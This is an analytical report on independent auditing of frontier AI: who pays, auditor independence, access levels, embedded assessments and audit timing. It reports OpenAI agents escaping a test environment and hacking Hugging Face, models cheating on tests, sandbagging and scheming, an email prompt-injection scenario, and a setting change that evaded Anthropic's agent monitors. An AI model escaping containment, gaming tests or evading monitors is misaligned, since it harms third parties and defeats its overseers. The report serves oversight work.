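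### Independence rules and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues propose several independence rules from other professions, most of which would cost the field some of its few experts.

Other fields often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. This limit is hard to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its income from each. It could lower that share by taking on other work, but consulting for AI companies would create a new conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit.

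Auditors who own shares in a developer may lose money by criticising it. The proposed rule would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. A complete ban would exclude many experts, and people who have left a private company often cannot sell their shares quickly.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Without one, an auditor who hopes for a job at the developer may go easy on it, and a former employee may end up judging friends or their own past work. But recent employees know the systems best. As a compromise, they could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. The lead might then become a figurehead, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that requiring lead auditors to sign the findings could help prevent this.

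Disclosing the terms of the audit takes less expertise. Most contracts between developers and evaluators are confidential, and sometimes even the evaluator's identity is secret. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has written a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the fee must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The standard also covers limits on the evaluator's access and on what it may publish. However, evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and disclosing a conflict lets readers give the report less weight but doesn't remove the conflict.

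### Changing who pays

Payment through a third party would deal with the conflict more directly. The money could come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors or a levy on the industry. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they may care little about harms their policies exclude. A levy would spread the cost, but if developers controlled the body that spent the money, they would still choose their auditors collectively. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model because the evidence is thin, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

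Anthropic has stayed with direct payment for now. In September 2026 it announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation while saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

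Accenture also has Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, a programming tool. A limit on fees from one client would not cover this tie, because the auditor is the customer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Accenture is operationally independent of Anthropic without knowing how much of its work relies on Claude Code.

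### Accreditation and oversight

Accreditation would help buyers tell competent auditors from weak ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates in specialities such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, so the scheme would not shrink an already small field. But accreditation mainly tests what auditors know, and the Gujarat auditors already had certificates.

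Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would inspect audits and could fine auditors for serious violations. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. To make the body harder to capture, they want several governments to appoint board members and a significant share of the board to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The main drawback is delay, because the body would need new laws before it could punish anyone.

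US companies still hire and pay the firms that audit them, which limits what PCAOB oversight can achieve. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform did not include this. An overseer like the PCAOB checks auditors' work, much as the engineers in Gujarat did, but it does not assign auditors at random or pay them centrally. The Gujarat experiment cannot show whether checking alone would have worked.

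### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that METR published between October 2025 and November 2026 are a good test of these safeguards. METR takes no money from frontier developers, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It can therefore upset Anthropic without losing funding, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do the reviews.

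In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. A survey about how people inside the company used the model had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

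METR published two versions of this review. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the update covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR recommends reading the original. If METR had published only the update, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes before the public learned of them.

Anthropic's control over the text of reviews has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the company's feedback led only to minor changes that left the conclusions intact. Such disclosures are useful, but a veto power still distorts the public record, because readers never see a review that a company has blocked.

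Anthropic announced better terms for evaluators on 15 October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators received access similar to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without a veto.

Anthropic could still redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help competitors. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they must take on trust.

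METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

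### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for four main reasons:

- METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
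- METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's own funding came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The argument about the RAND grant is the weakest, since Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR. The point about free model use is stronger, because refusing developers' money doesn't settle whether free use of their models should count as funding. A staff of 35 may be enough to check a written argument, but it could not monitor a company of thousands.

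The social ties are harder to assess. METR showed signs of independence when it criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and disagreed with the company over the threshold in November. But in both reviews it also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It may have agreed because the risk really was low or because its staff trust people they know, and we can't tell which from the reviews alone. A second auditor with the same access but without the ties could repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

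The October terms gave METR more access and freedom to publish, but no power to insist on either. Gyges compares METR with bank supervisors, whom banks cannot send away. An auditor would need a binding contract or a law to get similar protection.

METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work has become much deeper since then, but Anthropic still decides whether that work continues.

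### Protection for uninvited auditors

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day, but the engineers came unannounced. People who test an AI product through an ordinary account have a similar advantage, because the company does not know they are auditors.

Some tests only work if the company treats the auditor like any other user. For example, an auditor who gets special treatment would learn little about whether the company notices criminals who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. But an auditor who runs such a test without permission could lose the accounts, on top of the legal risks that uninvited auditors already face.

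Brundage and colleagues therefore want a "safe harbour" that would protect researchers from legal action and account suspension. To qualify, researchers would have to follow published rules for testing, report flaws responsibly, avoid stealing or misusing sensitive information and obey other laws. These conditions are meant to stop attackers from posing as researchers. Honest researchers would still face some risk, because in a dispute they would have to prove that they had followed the rules.

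Even without legislation, developers could publicly permit people to test their products and promise not to retaliate against those who report problems, as many companies already do for security flaws. However, such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and that company decides which tests it covers.

Invited auditors may need legal protection too. A developer could sue over a critical report that hurt its sales or share price, and most auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine. Without it, auditors might reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, where audits matter most. Brundage and colleagues support limited protection for auditors but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable when a system causes harm.

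## How much should an audit cover, and how deep must access go?

An auditor with no conflicts of interest can still mislead people by examining too little. The narrowest audit covers only a model, such as the one that scores applicants inside a hiring tool. A broader audit covers the system, which is the model together with the software around it, its settings and the people who act on its results. The broadest audit covers the organisation that builds or runs the system.

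Suppose a vendor sells the same scoring model to two employers with similar applicants. The first employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, which is 50% of the men and 45% of the women, so its impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The second interviews only people who score above 80, which is 20% of the men and 12% of the women, so its ratio is 0.60. An auditor who examined the model without knowing the cut-offs could not tell that the second employer falls below a 0.8 threshold. An audit of that employer's whole system, including the cut-off, would find the shortfall. The auditor would have to examine the organisation to learn whether anyone checks the ratio when a manager moves the cut-off.

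### Audits of whole systems

About 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system, according to a count cited in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026). The paper's own review looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system interacts with its surroundings.

The review included 58 documents from 4,259 search results, about a third of which were duplicates. Of the 58, 38 proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Twenty dealt with health care, and only 17 with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems (those that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images). The search took place in November 2024 and covered only documents in English, so the review misses the audits inside frontier developers that began in 2026. It also cannot show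 how many unpublished audits companies carry out.

Davis and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where auditors have checked how components work together since the 1960s. If a fault arises from a combination of parts, auditors have to test the combination. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to a software update that went into service without adequate review and partly to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. The crashes happened even though such audits are mandatory in aviation, so requiring an audit does not guarantee that it will be careful.

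### Four errors from too narrow a scope

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Developers have many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known product misses the rest, a problem called "portfolio blindness". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An accurate audit of OpenAI's public chatbot that month could still have missed the danger.

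"Configuration drift" occurs when a company changes the system around a model after the audit. For example, an auditor might test a customer service chatbot that can only write replies. If the company lets the same model issue refunds a month later, the audit no longer describes the product.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. An assistant that reads email and a tool that makes bank transfers may each be harmless alone, but if a company connects them, a stranger might be able to move money by hiding instructions in an email. Conversely, strong controls can keep a system's risk low even if the model inside it has worrying tendencies.

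The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to combine evidence on a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If a company cannot account for how it used its chips, it may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about.

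Not every audit should cover a whole company, however. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool is legal needs a finding about that tool, not a report on the vendor's governance. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of single parts, provided the auditor explains how the findings relate to the rest of the company. The case for a wider scope is stronger for frontier developers, and METR already assessed companies instead of single models in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

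### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit costs more if it covers more of the company and if the auditor checks the company's statements instead of accepting them. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose combine how much an audit covers with how much the auditor checks. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost |
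|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
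| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

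The methods also change with each level. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, attempt some red teaming and read what the company gives them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and check that the model they are testing is the one the company released. AAL-3 auditors monitor models and computing power continuously and review major decisions as managers make them. At AAL-4, several independent teams verify each other's conclusions, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

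An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the company's own test results hold up and that it followed its release procedure. Only AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who assumes the company is actively cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

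They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. They give a single cost estimate for the top two levels, which looks low for AAL-4 because it adds teams and hardware tests to everything in AAL-3.

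Real assessments have used much less staff time than even AAL-1 allows for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. Charnock and colleagues report that the on-site work lasted six days, which amounts to at most 18 working days across the three investigators.

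The investigation also doesn't fit neatly on the AAL scale. The investigators read internal transcripts of what the agents had done, which an ordinary user could never see. But they could not query the model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it, and they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Readers could not have learned any of this from a single level, so auditors should also list what they could and could not examine.

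Money is probably not the main obstacle to deeper audits. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in evaluation. That would pay for general capacity, not a particular audit, but it is far more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate the highest levels would cost.

### Why black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why auditors should have more than black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so the tests may miss those that produce dangerous answers. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, and so search for failures more efficiently.

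Black-box access also makes it hard to test parts of a system separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. If the filter is the only protection, anyone who finds a way around it will get the recipe. An auditor who can switch off the filter can check whether the model refuses on its own.

An auditor may find a failure without learning its cause. The auditor could ask the model to explain it, but models' explanations of their own reasoning are often unreliable. Examining the model's internals may help the auditor find the cause, so that the developer can fix it instead of blocking bad answers one at a time.

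More access doesn't guarantee a better audit. Researchers still cannot read a model's intentions directly from its weights, so an auditor with white-box access and poor methods may learn little. Some claims can be checked with much less access. To calculate impact ratios, for example, an auditor needs applicants' groups and results but not the model's weights. The best way to decide how much access an audit needs is to ask what evidence could prove the claim wrong.

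### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor who learns how a company trains its models could pass the method to a competitor, on purpose or by accident. If hackers broke into the auditor's network, they could steal a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Privacy law limits access to some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

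Charnock and colleagues argue that auditors should often work on the developer's premises for this reason. Remote auditors typically need passwords or other credentials that work over the internet, which attackers can steal. On site, the developer can issue its own laptops, log what auditors do and check any material before it leaves the building. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work this way, with lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent disputes, experts may have to read source code on the owner's secured computers and leave without a copy.

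Some software is also designed to let an auditor test a model without seeing the developer's secrets, and without showing the developer the tests. A developer that knew the tests in advance could train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues describe one such tool, PySyft, from the nonprofit OpenMined. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested it on specialised chips, but so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use.

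Contracts can deal with some of the remaining risk. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, accept liability for leaks and promise not to join a competitor for a fixed period. Charnock and colleagues point out that under strict enough rules, auditors might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, some of whom can move straight to a rival.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and an AI auditor's notes could likewise end up in a lawsuit. While audits are voluntary, only companies that invite auditors take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will mostly have to bear it, because an audit that could never embarrass the company would not reassure anyone.

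One protection they mention, an exit clause, goes too far because it could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. If developers used such clauses whenever the findings were bad, the public would see only the good ones. Brundage and colleagues borrow a better approach from financial auditing, in which the auditor should count a company's refusal of access against it unless the company has an adequate reason.

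### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify the agents' activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice this flaw.

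Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, makes a similar argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. It also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. And models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

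Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments begin with three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models try to deceive people or cheat on tasks. Their main recommendations are:

- Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work. If the developer refuses a request, it should give a specific reason.
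- The work should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months.
- The developer may redact sensitive information but not findings it dislikes, and assessors should state whether the redactions affect their conclusions.
- A named senior employee should be responsible for the company's response. Serious problems that remain unresolved should go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government.

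Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a narrower design, in which developers make safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This should produce clear conclusions, because everyone knows in advance what the evaluator is judging. But a developer may make no claim about a risk it has overlooked. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to find problems that nobody thought to ask about, which requires more freedom to explore. An assessor could test the claims and reserve some time for open-ended investigation.

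Embedded work also requires scarce experts. Few organisations can do it, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some may have to move staff from research or pre-release model testing. Apollo adds that the work may achieve little if the findings don't influence the developer's decisions.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic describes the access it announced for METR on 15 October as "employee-like". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The company also gave them hardware and workspace. This is close to the access that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

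It is also a large change from METR's earlier reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to one review before the announcement and published it five days after. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge whether the company's argument made sense but could not check the evidence behind it.

With the new access, METR produced its report on the speed of Anthropic's research within three weeks, but most of the key evidence was redacted. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where experts might disagree.

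Deeper access has thus shifted part of the problem from what auditors can see to what the public report discloses. Anthropic says the redacted material could help other developers. That is a legitimate reason to redact, but outsiders cannot check whether it applies to each passage, while a regulator or a second auditor with access to the full text could.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

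### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
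| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which its researchers analyse with Goodfire's own software |

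Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more ambitious. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and plan to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what an employee tells them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they may say so publicly, but readers would not know what it was.

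Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The work lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing but not for the assessment itself, and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Its contract bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report will therefore omit the kind of model involved in the Hugging Face incident, which is an example of portfolio blindness. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so the restriction affects the public more than the people who oversee the company.

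The evaluators say their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo does not think its terms allow a credible assessment of this kind. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

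Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but agrees that they do not fulfil the pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had promised. OpenAI may be right about the accord, which requires an outside assessment of a company's controls but not employee-like access.

OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027, although the two have not settled the details. Until access widens, the evaluators are more likely to find problems than to rule them out. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. Evidence from one part of one model's training could disprove that claim but could not confirm it for the rest.

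## When should an audit take place, and how long do its findings hold?

Early in an AI system's life, its developer can still change almost anything, but an auditor has little to test. Later, there is more to test, but mistakes are harder to fix. The table compares seven possible times for an audit.

| Moment | What an auditor can learn | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether the purpose, planned data and pass criteria make sense | Everything, including whether to build the system |
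| Training | How the model's behaviour develops and what the training rewards | The training data, the scoring rules and the rest of the training |
| Internal use | What the model does with employees' permissions, and whether monitoring notices | Permissions, monitoring and the decision to release |
| Just before release | How a nearly finished version performs on chosen tests | Safeguards and the release date, but rarely the training |
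| After release | How the system behaves with real users | Settings, filters and later versions |
| After an incident | What went wrong, and who knew | The controls that failed |
| Fixed intervals | What has changed across the company since the last audit | Company policies and future versions |

At the design stage, an auditor might learn that a vendor plans to train a hiring tool on an employer's past decisions, in which managers favoured men. The vendor can still easily choose other data at this point. After release, it would have to retrain the tool, and some applicants would already have missed out on jobs. The vendor can also decide at the design stage to record which version of the tool makes each decision, which later auditors may need to know.

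### Training and internal use

While training a model, developers save copies of it called checkpoints. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine how a model changes along the way. The main reason is to look for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model might show signs of this partway through training and none by the end. Apollo proposes three kinds of review:

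- Assessors test several checkpoints, or send the developer tests to run on them.
- Assessors inspect the training material, including the tasks and the scoring rules. This can show whether training repeatedly rewarded bad behaviour, which tests of checkpoints cannot establish.
- The developer keeps a log of the problems its staff noticed and what they did about them. If staff keep responding to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, the signs may disappear while the cause remains.

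These reviews can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. However, Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a clear case of scheming outside experiments, so nobody can confirm that the tests would work. Apollo also intends to carry out such reviews itself.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A reviewer who inspected the scoring rules might have found this before the breach.

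Apollo Research expects developers to use their most advanced systems internally for long periods and possibly never release some of them. An audit tied to release would miss any model that a company keeps to itself. If an auditor finds a problem during internal use, the company can still take away the model's permissions before any customer depends on it.

### Just before release

Testing just before release makes sense for several reasons. The model is nearly finished, so the results describe roughly what the public will get, and the company can still hold it back. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that once a system is in use, developers have to correct it quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. A regulator may also have the most leverage before release if the company needs its permission to release the model,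 as under the MONITOR Act.

The most obvious limit on an audit before release is time. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before release and now sometimes get five days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. In five days, a team can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or follow up a surprising result.

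The version tested may also differ from the version the public gets. A developer might continue training or change a filter after the tests. The difference can also be deliberate. When models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had weakened their safeguards against hacking, and the public versions had stronger ones. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to find out the worst a model can do, but the results don't show how the public version behaves.

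Harm can also come before the final tests begin. In September 2026, Apollo Research made this point about the Hugging Face incident. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". The dates of the incident support this. Constantin reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models in testing reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. The most capable model involved was still unreleased when OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, so a test in the last days before that model's release would have come too late.

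Tests of finished models can still reveal this kind of behaviour. On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the attack, had tried to cheat in 12.6% of its test runs, according to Axios. An auditor who had seen a similar result in June would have had good reason to ask how secure OpenAI's test environment was.

But an earlier audit might not have prevented the incident. OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs and carried on. An auditor with the same information would have needed the power to stop the evaluation, or someone at the company who had to respond.

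### After release and after an incident

Some problems appear only once people use a system. Vadlamani and colleagues give three reasons: its input data may change, users may adapt to it, and people may find uses that nobody planned. Suppose a vendor tests a hiring tool on CVs that applicants wrote themselves. If most applicants later use chatbots to write their CVs, the tool may no longer distinguish good candidates from weak ones.

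An auditor who examines a tool after release must decide which uses to count, since the tool may fail because someone used it in a way the developer warned against. It may also take years to learn whether the tool was right, for example when it predicts whether a patient's cancer will return.

After an incident, auditors know where to look, and the company is under pressure to give them access. METR and Redwood Research were able to read internal transcripts because OpenAI's agents had already caused harm. Even so, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limits of that investigation as more alarming than the incident's details.

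An investigation can also produce a test for later use. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to repeat a successful attack after the developer had fixed the problem, and again as the system changed. To repeat it, the auditor has to record the attack's goal, the sequence of inputs, the context, the basis for judging the result and the system's version. The test shows whether the same failure has returned, but it may miss new ones.

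### METR's periodic assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was a pilot for a different kind of timing. METR assessed companies over a fixed period, regardless of when they released models, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically. The procedure had four main steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.
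2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report.

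According to the redaction statement in the public version, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR decided what counted as important, and it discloses that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note in the text.

The companies could also leave the pilot without the public finding out, as long as they left before approving any of their non-public information for the report. Readers therefore would not know if a fifth company had joined and left.

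The main advantage of this procedure is that a company cannot postpone the audit by postponing a release. The main drawback is delay. METR published the report in May, about two months after the window closed, and expected the risk it had assessed to grow substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, more than half a year after the first window.

Fixed dates are also predictable, so a company can behave well for the audit and relax afterwards. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates audits over 12 rounds to compare schedules, including a single audit, an audit every third round and audits in four randomly selected rounds. Another schedule starts with two audits, and if either finds a large enough gap, the auditor checks every round after that. This would let auditors concentrate on companies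 they have reason to suspect.

### A measured case of drift

Drift is a change in a system, its users or its inputs that makes earlier test results unreliable. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured it by repeating an audit a year later. In the audit, language models played an investor who read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied.

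Only one of the four models from September 2025 was still available under the same name in September 2026. This was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a fixed date in its name, which should mean that it stays the same. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts both times. In 2025 it offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders, and in 2026 the difference was €12,966. An advantage for founders with French names over those with White American names disappeared.

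Facchini tested nine such effects together. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in the overall pattern would occur by chance about 1 time in 200. No single effect changed enough to pass the strictest test, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect. Facchini repeated the audit after another five weeks and found no detectable change, which makes it less likely that the model just varies from run to run.

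The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed the infrastructure or settings around the model, or replaced the model while keeping its name. The 2025 records also lack the label that shows which model answered, though the code Facchini used requested the right model.

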